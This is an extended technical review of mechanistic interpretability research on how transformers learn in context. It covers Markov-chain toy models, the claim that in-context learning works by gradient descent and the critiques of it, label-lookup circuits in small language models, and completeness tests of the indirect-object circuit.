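If a prompt reads "sunny, sunny, sunny, rainy", a model can't predict the next day by counting what followed earlier rainy days, because there are none. A model can do better if it was trained on two climates, a steady one where each day's weather has a 0.9 probability of matching the previous day's, and a changeable one where that probability is 0.1. The prompt's three transitions have a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 in the steady climate and 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 in the changeable one. If the climates are equally common, there is a 90% chance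 that this is the steady one, and an 82% chance of more rain.

Recognising the climate and counting are both forms of in-context learning. Recognising the climate takes less evidence, but it fails if the prompt comes from a climate that was not in the training data, whereas counting works for any climate if the prompt is long enough.

### One network, four strategies

Cole Gibson, Wenping Cui and Gautam Reddy trained two-layer transformers on a larger version of this problem, as they describe in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. They generated $K$ random Markov chains with ten states each, and took every training sequence from one of those chains. An earlier paper, *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024), had already found that such networks use four strategies:

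| | Using single states | Using neighbouring pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | Predict the states that have been most common in the prompt | Predict whatever has usually followed the current state |
| Recognising | Find the training chain in which these states are this common | Find the training chain with these transitions |

Single states would be useless for telling the two climates apart, since both are sunny half the time.

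Every network began by counting single states. With fewer than about 94 training chains, it then learned to recognise chains, at first from single states and gradually from pairs. With more than 94, it abruptly learned to count pairs, which also worked on new chains. If training went on long enough, the network could then switch to recognising the training chains and get worse on new ones. Gibson and colleagues estimate that this switch never happens above about 7,000 chains, based on extrapolating how long it takes as the number of training chains grows. Another method gave about 5,000.

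The researchers traced the circuits by cutting one connection at a time and measuring how much the predictions changed. The network counts pairs with what they call a statistical induction head. It has the usual two steps, but the second layer averages over all the matches. If rain followed rain three times in the prompt and sun followed rain once, the network predicts a 75% chance that rain will follow rain again.

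The circuit that recognises chains from pairs works differently:

$$v = \frac{f(s_0, s_1) + f(s_1, s_2) + \dots + f(s_{n-1}, s_n)}{n}, \qquad p = g(s_n, v)$$

The first layer, $f$, turns each pair of neighbouring states in the sequence $s_0$ to $s_n$ into a vector. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole prompt, without looking for matches. The last MLP block, $g$, combines the average $v$ with the current state $s_n$ to produce the prediction $p$. The researchers call this circuit a task recognition head, although it uses both layers.

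The circuit needs MLP blocks. If $f$ just added a vector for one state to a vector for the next, the average would record how common each state was but not which state followed which. The attention-only models in which researchers discovered induction heads therefore could not have contained this circuit. This is a clear example of the streetlight problem, because leaving out the MLP blocks, which were hard to understand, also ruled out the rival mechanism.

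The researchers confirmed what the average does by copying $v$ from a sequence generated by one chain into a run on another chain's sequence. The network then predicted according to the first chain. Task vectors in language models have a similar effect, so the circuit might plausibly explain how they arise. But Gibson and colleagues note that nobody had yet found a circuit of this kind in a large language model.

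### The same training, different mechanisms

Near the threshold of 94 chains, the circuit that forms depends on chance. The researchers trained 64 networks with different random seeds. Some developed an induction head early, while others still had none after 50,000 training steps.

They explain this as a race between memorisation and the induction head. The circuit that predicts better early in training gets more influence over the output, and therefore more of the training signal, which holds back the other. More chains take longer to memorise, so a larger $K$ gives the induction head more time to develop. To test this, they slowed the growth of the induction circuit, and the threshold roughly doubled. When they instead sped up memorisation by giving the network the identity of each chain, the threshold rose about tenfold.

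The upper threshold, the number of chains at which task recognition stops helping, seems to depend on capacity. In a simplified version of the task recognition circuit, removing one hidden layer from the final MLP block lowered this threshold by a factor of ten. Adding a layer to the part that encodes the pairs made almost no difference. The main difficulty is apparently storing and retrieving thousands of transition tables.

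Even perfect behaviour doesn't identify the mechanism that produces it. The stripped-down circuit could also learn to predict new chains about as well as an induction head does, if it trained on enough chains and $v$ had about 100 dimensions, one for each entry in a ten-by-ten table of transitions. A full transformer of about that width still went through all four phases when the researchers forced its second layer to attend evenly, which makes an induction head impossible. Someone who saw only the predictions on new chains could easily have credited them to induction.

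The study also offers a theory of why induction heads form suddenly. In a simplified transformer, weak statistical regularities in the data slowly push the weights towards the induction circuit. The loss barely changes until the circuit is nearly in place and then drops sharply. For sequences of length $N$, the theory predicts that the number of training steps this takes grows roughly as

$$\tau \sim \frac{2N}{(\ln N)^2}$$

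Under Gibson and colleagues' theory, the change should take about 62% more training steps when the text length doubles from 512 to 1,024. But the formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted to language models implies about 35% fewer steps when the length doubles and the number of texts per step stays the same. Gibson and colleagues say that their theory doesn't capture more sophisticated training methods or ways of encoding position, and natural text is much more varied than a Markov chain. The theory may explain why the change is abrupt, but it should not be used to predict when the change will happen in a language model.

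### Gradient descent inside a transformer

In late 2022, two groups proposed a quite different explanation, based on gradient descent, the method researchers use to train neural networks. Gradient descent repeatedly changes a network's weights a little, in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) and *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) suggested that a transformer might run something like gradient descent on the demonstrations while it processes a prompt. The transformer's own weights would stay fixed while it updated the weights of a small model represented in its activations.

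Both groups studied linear regression, where each demonstration is an input $x_i$ with an output $y_i$ and the hidden rule is $y = Wx$. The loss over $N$ demonstrations is

$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert W x_i - y_i\rVert^2$$

Starting from $W = 0$, one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives this prediction for a query $x$:

$$\hat y = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

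An attention head can compute the same sum. It compares the query with each $x_i$, uses the result as the attention weight, and copies $y_i$ in proportion to that weight. The only change von Oswald and colleagues made to standard attention was to drop the softmax, the operation that makes the weights add up to one.

For example, suppose the rule is "double the number", the demonstrations are 1 → 2, 2 → 4 and 3 → 6, the query is 4 and the learning rate is 0.2. One step of gradient descent moves $W$ from 0 to 0.2 × 28/3, or about 1.87, and predicts 7.47. The attention head weights the three outputs by 4, 8 and 12, giving a weighted sum of 112. Multiplying this by 0.2/3 also gives 7.47. The right answer is 8, and more layers could take more steps towards it.

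This proves that attention can do gradient descent, but not that training would produce such weights. To test that, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of this kind on random regression problems. The evidence that this one-layer model learned to do gradient descent is unusually strong by the standards of interpretability. Its predictions almost exactly matched those of one gradient descent step, including on inputs larger than any in training. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights could also be averaged with the handmade ones without increasing the loss.

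The evidence is weaker for deeper models. They did better than the same number of gradient descent steps, so the researchers compared them with an improved version of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs. This version matched a five-layer model almost perfectly, but only after the researchers tuned ten extra parameters, and averaging the weights now worsened performance. The match was also worse with softmax attention, which most language models use.

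Akyürek and colleagues found that a model's depth affected which algorithm it resembled most. One-layer models most resembled a single step of gradient descent, though not closely. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, which finds the best-fitting rule but prefers small weights. Models with eight or more layers matched ordinary least squares, which finds the best-fitting rule without that preference. When they added noise to the data, a large model switched to ridge regression, and its preference for small weights was just as strong as statistical theory recommends. Gradient descent was therefore the best description of only the one-layer models.

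The two papers differ in how far they generalise. Akyürek and colleagues wrote about "some" in-context learning. Von Oswald and colleagues hypothesised that transformers trained to predict the next item in a sequence learn in context by gradient-based optimisation, and they put the claim in their title. Just before stating the hypothesis, they wrote that they expected their findings to "only explain a limited part of a complex process".

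### Testing the idea in language models

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) separates two hypotheses. The first, which the constructions prove, is that for a given task, some set of transformer weights makes in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. The second is that this equivalence holds for any well-defined task in models trained on ordinary text. The toy models provide little evidence about the second hypothesis because they were trained only on the kind of problem used to test them.

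They compared the two kinds of learning in LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, on four classification datasets. The model either received up to eight demonstrations in its prompt or was trained on the same demonstrations by gradient descent. The results differed in accuracy and in which words the model ranked as most likely. On news topics, training on eight demonstrations gave an accuracy of only 42%. Training on 512 gave 69%, which is comparable to the model's accuracy with far fewer demonstrations in its prompt.

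A defender could object that the hypothesis concerns a small model hidden inside the large one, which training all of LLaMA's weights imitates poorly. To address this, Shen and colleagues also trained only part of one layer, chosen using clues from the toy studies, but the gap remained. They could not search every possible part, and they conclude that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

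Two of Shen and colleagues' other arguments are less persuasive. The first is that the handmade construction requires more than 99.99% of the entries in some matrices to be zero, while LLaMA's matrices have far fewer zeros. But von Oswald and colleagues had pointed out that only certain products of the matrices need to match, so the individual matrices could look quite different. The second is that the order of demonstrations affects a language model's answers, while gradient descent on the whole set ignores order. This rules out an exact equivalence, but it also rules out least squares and every other method that ignores order, so it gives little reason to doubt gradient descent in particular.

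*Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, a 2023 paper by a different group, claimed direct evidence from language models. It reported that demonstrations change a model's internal activations in much the same direction as training on those demonstrations does. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* and added untrained models as a baseline, which the original lacked. Untrained models cannot learn in context, so any similarity they show must come from something else.

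Changes to the attention outputs had an average similarity of 0.09 across five datasets in both trained and untrained models, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The original measure had also normalised the activations before comparing them. Deutch and colleagues show that this can give two random changes a score of 0.25 if they are large enough, while the real model averaged only 0.19 on that measure. A second comparison, of attention weights, supported the original claim more, with averages of 0.22 for trained models and 0.15 for untrained ones.

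They also identify a structural problem. In training, the change to each layer depends on the layers after it, because the error is measured at the end of the network and passed backwards. But when a model reads a prompt, each layer can depend only on the layers before it. A version of gradient descent with the same limit raised the average similarity of attention outputs from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low.

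### A version that cannot fail

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, revive the idea in a more general form. Let $a$ be the output of an attention layer for a query without any context, $a'$ its output with the context, and $W$ the first weight matrix of the MLP block that follows. Define

$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a' - a)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

Then $(W + \Delta W)\,a = W a'$, so removing the context and changing the weights by $\Delta W$ gives the same result as leaving the context in. $\Delta W$ changes as the model reads more tokens, and the researchers show that these successive changes can be written as steps of gradient descent.

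This identity holds for softmax attention and real prompts, which earlier constructions struggled with, but it also holds more generally, including for recurrent networks and models with random weights. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that the model never computes $\Delta W$, and that any series of additive changes can be written as gradient steps on a suitably chosen loss. Because the identity holds for an untrained network, it cannot explain what training added. It also holds whether a model uses induction heads or function vectors.

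To show that the weight changes are more than algebra, the researchers compared them with real training in a transformer that had learned linear regression. Both reduced the error similarly, and their weight changes pointed in similar directions. This is a proper test because it could have failed, but it again covers only linear regression.

Newer work on toy models also suggests caution about inferring an algorithm from its results. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) describes a small transformer that is about as accurate as four steps of gradient descent, although it seems too simple to carry out four steps by the known construction. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) proves that a one-layer transformer trained to imitate ordinary gradient descent instead learns a variant that rescales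 the gradient. If a network can learn a different algorithm from the one it was trained to imitate, a rough match in accuracy is poor evidence of which algorithm a language model uses, since it was not trained to imitate any.

Shen and colleagues observe that gradient descent has been around for decades and is well understood, while in-context learning is recent and puzzling. This contrast helps explain why the idea that in-context learning works by gradient descent caught on, and induction heads had much the same appeal. The overreach came mainly from extending a sound result about one-layer models to language models, and critics published tests of that extension within about a year.

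### From toy models to language models

A construction doesn't support even the weakest claim on the ladder, because it shows only that a transformer could contain a mechanism, not that any trained model does. A fully traced toy model can support the stronger claims, but only about that model. In the Markov chain study, the balance between mechanisms depended on the number of chains $K$, the width of the network, the length of training and sometimes the random seed. Nobody knows what the equivalent of $K$ would be for web text, which contains some tasks millions of times and others hardly ever.

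Researchers can narrow the gap by giving artificial problems to real language models. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on hidden Markov models, in which a hidden state produces noisy observations and the language model must predict the next one. With longer prompts, the predictions generally approached the best possible. But no single known algorithm matched the models in all 75 settings, and three families of algorithms remained plausible.

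The researchers then proved that a transformer can implement all three. The proofs did not show which one a model uses, so Dai and colleagues looked for each algorithm's signature in the residual stream and intervened on it. The models used different representations in different settings. Some information was readable in early layers but not used by later ones, and Li and colleagues had found a similar gap with task vectors. The sequences are still artificial, but the models were at least trained on ordinary text.

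Experiments on small models can predict how larger models will behave. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that several differences between architectures, predicted from experiments on artificial data, later appeared in models about 80 times larger. For instance, models that compress earlier text into a running state were worse at retrieving information from it, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training. A prediction about how quickly architectures learn to chain facts together remains untested, because none of the large models could reliably chain even two.

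Those predictions concern what a model can do, which is easier to check than how it does it. The Markov chain study also suggests a prediction about mechanisms. If language models behave like the small transformers, they should recognise tasks that were common in training and rely more on matching and copying for pairings they have never seen. That would help explain why removing induction heads hurt performance so much in Crosbie and Shutova's letter tasks and so little in Yin and Steinhardt's experiments.

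## Evidence from tracing a whole circuit: looking up labels in the prompt

Ablation and activation patching usually test one group of components at a time. Some researchers have tried to trace a whole computation from the demonstrations to the answer, intervening separately at each step. They have made the most progress on sentence classification, where models seem to find the demonstrations most like the query and copy their labels.

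### Two kinds of retrieval

The usual word for this is "retrieval", which can also mean recalling something from the weights, as a model must do to answer "Nairobi". "Label retrieval" means only searching the prompt, which a model has to do for made-up labels such as "foo" and "bar".

*Task Schema and Binding* (2025) provides some evidence that models handle the kind of answer separately from the particular answer. Patching late MLP activations from a prompt that paired names with foods into one that paired names with sports shifted the model's predictions towards foods in every trial. When the residual stream from a prompt where Tim went with basketball was patched into one where Tim went with tennis, the model answered "basketball" in only 62% of cases. The two patches involved different components, so the results aren't directly comparable, but a specific pairing from the prompt seems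 harder to transfer than a type of answer.

### Label words as storage

*Label Words are Anchors* (2023) proposed that the model collects information about each demonstration at its label word in early layers, then reads that information from the label words in later layers to make its prediction.

Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, looked for the attention heads that read labels from the prompt. They labelled sentences "foo" and "bar" and found twelve important heads in each of two models, Llama-7B and GPT-J, with six favouring "foo" and six favouring "bar". Disabling the six heads that favoured the correct label cut average accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%. They proposed that these heads compare the query with each demonstration and copy the labels of the closest matches.

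Guessing would give 50%, so an accuracy of 24.4% means the models had mostly switched to the other label. Disabling the "foo" heads when "bar" was the right answer even raised Llama-7B's accuracy, from 89.0% to 99.2%. The heads clearly supply particular labels, but this doesn't show that they match sentences by class. The right answer was always the last label in the prompt, so a model could have scored 100% by repeating it.

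Cho, Kato and colleagues (2025) describe three steps in *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*. The model first encodes each input text at the token just before its label, such as the colon in "Label:". It then merges that encoding into the label token. Finally, the last token of the prompt, which holds the encoding of the query, attends to label tokens with similar encodings and copies their labels. They studied four models with 7–70 billion parameters on six classification datasets, using four demonstrations.

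To test the steps, they cut the attention connections that each one needs. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, with the connections cut in every layer:

| Connection cut | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 68.6% |
| From each demonstration's text to the token before its label | 38.0% |
| From the query's text to the last token | 40.2% |
| From the token before each label to the label | 65.1% |
| From the labels to the last token | 58.3% |
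| None, but no demonstrations in the prompt | 50.7% |

Cutting the same number of random connections never removed more than two points. Demonstrations added 17.9 points, and cutting the path from the labels to the last token removed 10.2 of them, so something else must have supplied the other 7.7. These results support a weaker claim than Cho and colleagues' conclusion that their circuit is dominant. Cho and colleagues suggest several bypasses, including one in which the last token reads from earlier colons that have already looked up a label.

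The merging step seems to matter even less. If the last token matches the query against encodings stored at the labels, blocking the storage should do about as much damage as blocking the reading, but it lowered performance by only 3.4 points. The text may reach the label tokens by a more direct route. Alternatively, much of what the last token takes from the labels could be the list of possible answers, which requires no matching.

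### The same path without a lookup

In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) object that cutting a connection can show that a circuit matters, but not that it is enough to do the task. To test whether it is enough, they kept only a few kinds of connection in Gemma-2 2B and replaced what passed through the others with activations from prompts of random words. They used five tasks, including naming capitals and putting verbs into the past tense.

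The simplest circuit allowed information to flow from each demonstrated input to its answer, and from the demonstrated answers and the query to the last token. It preserved at least 85% of normal accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60% on naming capital cities and on capitalising words. The researchers had to add connections between demonstrations to reach 90% on all five tasks.

They then tested whether the last token attends most to demonstrations that resemble the query. When they altered the words that set the attention weights but kept the task the same, accuracy barely changed. So the model wasn't looking up similar demonstrations on these tasks, although it used the same path from the demonstrated answers to the last token. Most of the function vector heads were also on that path. The path can apparently carry either a label to copy or a task to perform, so finding it doesn't show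 which algorithm the model is using.

### One prompt, step by step

Gao and Gao traced label retrieval in much more detail, in three models with 3–4 billion parameters. Here is a made-up prompt similar to theirs:

```
The sea was warm and calm -> foo
Someone stole my bike -> bar
Grandma's cake was delicious -> foo
The roof leaked all night -> bar
We laughed until midnight ->
```

The right answer is "foo". In their account, Qwen3-4B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, reaches it as follows:

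1. In the early layers, sixteen heads detect that a label has appeared before. Other heads later collect this signal at the final arrow.
2. In the middle layers, about twenty heads attend from each label to the sentence before it and write the sentence's class into the label's residual stream. The position of the first "foo" now holds both "foo" and, in effect, "pleasant".
3. Two heads write the class of the query at the final arrow.
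4. In the upper layers, about ninety heads, which Gao and Gao call readers, compare the query's class with the classes stored at the labels. They attend most to the labels that match and copy them.
5. About two dozen heads, called brakes, push against whichever label came last.

Attention weights must add up to one, so a head must attend somewhere even when it has nothing to copy. In that case, the readers attend to the first token of the prompt. The signal about repeated labels reduces their attention to the first token, which leaves more for the labels. One strong reader gave the first token 91% of its attention when no label repeated, compared with 21% when labels did repeat.

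Gao and Gao also tested why a model would develop a gate, by training tiny transformers with 3.4 million parameters. No gate formed when looking up a label always gave the right answer in training. When they made the answers unpredictable in prompts without repeated labels, a gate formed in all four of the networks that learned the task.

The gate is the least complete part of the account. Disabling the sixteen detectors in Qwen removed only about half the difference in the signal between prompts with and without repeated labels, and Gao and Gao don't know where the other half comes from. Only a quarter to a third of the signal's effect on the answer went through the twenty readers they tested. In the other two models, disabling the detectors changed the signal as expected but didn't have the predicted effect on the answer.

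### Paired prompts and random heads

For most of their tests, Gao and Gao wrote pairs of prompts that match token for token except in one place, then copied activations from one into the other. They measured the effect on the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, in nats.

The prompts in one pair differ only in that "foo" and "bar" are swapped throughout. Copying everything that attention reads at the label tokens, in every layer, reproduces the change in the answer exactly. Gao and Gao point out that this would also happen in an untrained transformer, since the labels are the only tokens that differ.

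A better test is to copy only the keys, which help to determine where a head attends, or only the values, which determine what it copies. These are the changes in the margin for eight of the most selective readers in Qwen:

| Difference between the prompts | Keys copied | Values copied |
|---|---|---|
| All labels swapped | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| One sentence replaced with one of the other class | −0.55 | +0.10 |

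Both differences should lower the margin. The swapped labels lowered it through the values, and the changed sentence lowered it through the keys. A lookup requires both effects, because the class of a sentence determines where the readers attend, and the label is what they copy. As a control, the researchers replaced a sentence with another of the same class and length, which changed the margin by only 0.08 nats.

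They also compared each group of heads with random heads from the same layers, and tested it on prompts they had not used to select it. Disabling twenty readers lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while disabling twenty random heads raised it by 0.02. The normal margin on prompts with twelve demonstrations was about 0.68 nats, or odds of roughly two to one, so without those readers the model had almost no preference for the right label.

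Disabling the 24 brakes raised the margin by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for random heads. The model also became biased towards the latest label. Gao and Gao conclude that the brakes correct the readers' tendency to favour recent demonstrations. As with the opposing groups among function vector heads, an experiment that disabled readers and brakes together could greatly underestimate the effect of each.

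### Dividing the credit among many heads

No head in Qwen directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 nats requires at least seven heads. Changing the margin by 1.3 nats between two prompts requires at least four, because a head's contribution could go from −0.2 to +0.2. In practice, when Gao and Gao changed the class of a sentence, 14 heads accounted for half of the direct change in the margin and 46 for 80% of it.

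Disabling heads one at a time would therefore miss most of the mechanism. When the researchers did this for 288 heads in Llama-3.2-3B, disabling any one of 271 of them changed the margin by no more than 0.03 nats. But disabling the 24 strongest brakes together raised the margin by 1.90 nats, and disabling the 20 strongest readers together lowered it by 0.56. Disabling random sets of the same sizes changed it by at most 0.12.

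Yu and Ananiadou needed to disable only six heads to change most answers, but a small effect can cause a large drop in accuracy. If the correct label leads the next most likely label by 0.3 nats on every prompt, disabling heads that contribute 0.5 nats to that lead takes accuracy from 100% to zero, even if dozens of other heads also contribute.

Gao and Gao also measured how much of a change in the answer the readers transmit. They used pairs of prompts that differed in the class of one sentence and copied the outputs of twenty readers from one prompt into the other. In Qwen, this transferred about 60% of the change in the margin (1.08 of 1.80 nats with rare words as labels, and 0.54 of 0.95 with labels such as "foo"). The same test transferred all of the change in SmolLM3-3B and about half in Llama-3.2-3B. The 60% figure covers twenty of about ninety readers in one model, so it isn't a general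 estimate of how much of in-context learning is label retrieval.

Even that 60% depends partly on later components. In Qwen, about 40% of the readers' effect reached the answer through MLP blocks in the last six layers, and another quarter to a third went through later attention heads.

The limit of 0.2 nats per head doesn't fully explain why the model uses so many readers. If low output were the only problem, a few readers with stronger outputs could replace the rest. Gao and Gao disabled seventeen of the twenty readers, which lowered the margin by 0.89 nats on prompts with rare words as labels. Multiplying the outputs of the remaining three by four recovered only about half of that, and multiplying them by eight made things worse. The other readers evidently carry information that these three don't.

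To test whether the circuit is enough, the researchers kept only the heads they had identified at the final arrow, along with the late MLP blocks, and replaced the outputs of all other heads. With 79 heads, the model kept about 60% of its margin. With 189, the margin was larger than normal because the discarded heads had on balance pushed the model away from the right answer.

This is strong evidence for the final stage of the lookup, but the test left all the earlier positions intact, including the label tokens where the model had already stored the classes. The 189 heads are also about a sixth of the model's heads, and Gao and Gao added more than half of them after finding the earlier set incomplete. The result also depends on what replaces the other heads' outputs. With average outputs from ordinary text, keeping the identified heads worked no better than keeping none. Gao and Gao argue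 that such averages push the model too far from its normal activations for the test to be informative.

### Is this induction?

In one sense, the readers do what Olsson and colleagues expected from their fuzzy induction hypothesis, which guessed that the more complex induction heads in large models match "more abstract and sophisticated linguistic features, rather than precise tokens". The heads that write a sentence's class into its label also do a version of the previous-token head's job. The hypothesis was published in 2022, so its defenders can't fairly be accused of stretching the definition to fit the new evidence. Olsson and colleagues had a few hand-picked examples, and there are now causal tests in three models.

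But they also claimed that the heads doing abstract matching are the same ones that copy repeated random tokens, and insisted that this was "not a metaphor or a blurring of the definition". Gao and Gao found nearly the opposite in Llama-3.2-3B, where the sixteen heads that scored highest on a standard induction test were hindering the lookup. Disabling them raised the margin by about a nat, and the readers in the middle layers shifted their attention from the first token to the labels.

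This is hard to reconcile with Crosbie and Shutova's finding that a larger Llama model became much worse at labelling word pairs without its top induction heads. The models and prompts differ, and running both tests on one model would help explain the conflict.

The timing also counts against a simple version of the induction account. Gao and Gao examined snapshots of two OLMo-2 models from different points in training. Both models could copy a repeated label at their earliest snapshots, after 21 and 42 billion tokens. Matching by class developed last. It appeared by 630 billion tokens in the 7-billion-parameter model and never appeared in the 1-billion-parameter model. The jump that Olsson and colleagues attributed to induction heads was over by about 5 billion tokens in their models. Gao and Gao's snapshots are far apart and each measurement used only thirty prompts, but the gap between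 the jump and class matching is large. If other models develop in the same order, the heads that formed during the jump were not yet looking up labels by class.

Even on a broad definition, induction covers only the matching and copying. The model must first represent the class of each sentence. Gao and Gao tried rules based on the third letter of a word or on digits, which the models didn't represent in a form that the lookup could use. Adding demonstrations didn't help. When they wrote the class into the relevant positions by hand on prompts of this sort, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. The lookup could work once it had classes to match, so much of the credit for successful labelling belongs to whatever produces them.

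The results therefore support match-and-copy as an algorithm for learning arbitrary labels. They don't show that the standard test reliably finds the heads that run it, and they provide little evidence about tasks with nothing to copy.

### When the labels mean something

Most everyday prompts use labels such as "positive" and "negative", which a model already associates with certain texts. To separate that knowledge from the lookup, Gao and Gao ran the same prompts with meaningful labels and with those labels exchanged. If $m_1$ is the margin with the normal labels and $m_2$ the margin with the exchanged ones, then

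$$R = \frac{m_1 + m_2}{2}, \qquad P = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{2}$$

where $R$ is the part that follows the demonstrations and $P$ is the part that follows the meanings of the words. In Qwen3-4B, $m_1$ was 5.40 nats and $m_2$ was 0.35, so $R$ was about 2.9 and $P$ about 2.5. Nearly half of the normal margin came from what the words mean, and that part lies mostly outside the circuit.

The original circuit preserved only between a quarter and a half of $R$ in the three models, so it wasn't enough even for that. In Qwen, the researchers had to add 110 heads that matter when the label is a real word but barely matter when it is "foo", so a study that used only meaningless labels would have missed them.

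They found readers, brakes and a gate in four Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. $R$ grew faster than $P$ as model size increased, which fits the finding that larger models are more likely to follow flipped labels. The 189 heads from the 4-billion-parameter model also preserved 79% of $R$ in that model's instruction-trained version.

### Longer prompts

Gao and Gao tried to predict how much attention a reader gives to the labels that match the query. In a slightly simplified form, their formula is

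$$m = \frac{n\,e^{L}}{n\,e^{L} + (N-n) + c}$$

where $N$ is the number of demonstrations, $n$ is the number that match, $e^L$ is how many times more weight a matching label gets than a non-matching one, and $c$ is the weight that goes to the rest of the prompt. The constants $L$ and $c$ differ from head to head.

Suppose a matching label gets three times the weight of a non-matching one and $c$ is 12. With six matches among twelve demonstrations, $m$ is 18/36, or 50%. With nine among eighteen, it rises to 27/48, or about 56%.

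The constants fitted on twelve demonstrations also worked fairly well on prompts with only one demonstration per class, with a median error of 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama. On eighteen demonstrations, the formula overestimated the attention for more than 90% of heads. The errors were 0.15 and 0.13, above the limit of 0.07 that Gao and Gao had set in advance, and they report the result as a failure. Each head seems to split a nearly fixed amount of attention among the matching labels, however many there are. One reader gave 18% of its attention to six matching labels and 19% to nine.

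### Title and scope

The title *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* is broader than the study, which is about labelling. The main account covers two classes, short sentences, single-token labels and up to twelve demonstrations. Gao and Gao list instruction following, long-form tasks and choosing among many classes as outside its scope, and write that "we want its boundary to be visible". They conclude that in-context learning is retrieval, but limit the claim to "this setting". They also list predictions that failed.

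The title is still somewhat misleading, because many readers will see it without the scope statement. "A circuit" does allow for other circuits, and at least one other seems necessary. None of the paper's prompts asks for a capital city or a translation, and Bakalova and colleagues found no sign that the model favoured demonstrations similar to the query when the task was to name capitals.

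## Evidence of the bias itself: choice of tasks, citations and comparable cases

Induction heads got more credit for few-shot learning than the evidence supports, at least on tasks such as translation and naming capitals. That alone does not show that interpretability researchers have a streetlight bias, because first explanations are often partly wrong, and people can overrate a mechanism for reasons unrelated to how well they understand it.

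A bias should leave other traces. Researchers would choose tasks because their tools can handle them, then treat the results as typical. Later papers would repeat a claim without its qualifications. Researchers would also more often credit a familiar mechanism with too much than overlook it.

The strongest evidence of bias would be a tendency for wrong explanations to favour the familiar mechanism, but this is hard to establish. Suppose five out of six wrong explanations favoured it. If mistakes in either direction were equally likely, at least five of the six would still do so 11% of the time. Researchers also test famous mechanisms more than obscure ones, so they will catch more of the false claims about them.

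### A task chosen because it was easy

The Redwood Research team that borrowed the streetlight joke also identified one of the field's best-known circuits. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the correct next word is "Mary". The model assigns a higher probability to the correct name than to the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences.

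A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that appear twice, and giving the one that is left. The researchers found 26 attention heads that seemed to do much the same. Some detect that "John" has already appeared, others steer attention away from "John", and a third group copies the remaining name to the output.

The team said it chose a task with distinct steps because it expected such a task to have a single circuit, while vaguer behaviour might come from many overlapping rules of thumb. This was a good reason to start there. But the team also suspected that most of what language models do is of the vaguer sort, and if so, success on this task is weak evidence about the rest.

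Even on this task, the explanation was incomplete. Wang and colleagues tested it by replacing the outputs of everything outside the circuit with averages from similar sentences containing three unrelated names. They then measured the margin, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. The full model's margin was 3.56, and the circuit kept 87% of it.

A circuit can pass this test and still leave out a second route to the same answer. The researchers therefore removed the same set of heads $K$ from both the circuit $C$ and the full model $M$, and compared the margins $F$ that remained:

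$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

If the circuit contains everything the model uses, this gap should be small for every choice of $K$. It was small for random sets and whole groups of heads, but when the researchers searched for the worst case, they found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original margin. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that oppose the right answer, kept about as much of the margin as the full circuit and had similarly large worst-case gaps. The 87% of the margin that the full circuit kept is therefore much weaker evidence that it is complete than it sounds.

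One of the researchers later ran a stricter test on the circuit and recovered only 50% of the margin. When the test preserved only the direct interactions between the circuit's heads, it recovered 22%.

The study also left out the MLP blocks, as the first work on induction heads had. Disabling any one of them after the first layer did little harm, but disabling all of them made the model unable to do the task. The result is a detailed account of which attention heads matter for a behaviour that also depends on the MLP blocks.

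Wang and colleagues reported most of these problems themselves, and wrote that their circuit "fails to pass the most challenging tests". Although they chose a task because it was easy to study, they did not force the familiar explanation onto it. Two of the heads in their circuit were induction heads. The researchers traced where the outputs went and found that these heads signal the position of the repeated name, rather than copying the answer as the familiar explanation would suggest.

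### The same circuit on altered sentences

The three-step method should fail if both names appear twice, as they do when the words "Mary was happy" come between the two halves of the example. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried sentences like this, and others in which the right name appears three times:

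| Times the right name appears | Full model's margin | Circuit's margin | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once (original task) | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The test itself made the circuit do far better than the model it came from on sentences the circuit should not have been able to handle. To run the circuit alone, researchers cut every connection outside it, which left the second "John" as the only word connected to the heads that detect repeated names. "John" is always the wrong answer, so the cuts steered the circuit away from it. Nobody could have noticed this on the original sentences, because "John" was the only repeated name in them.

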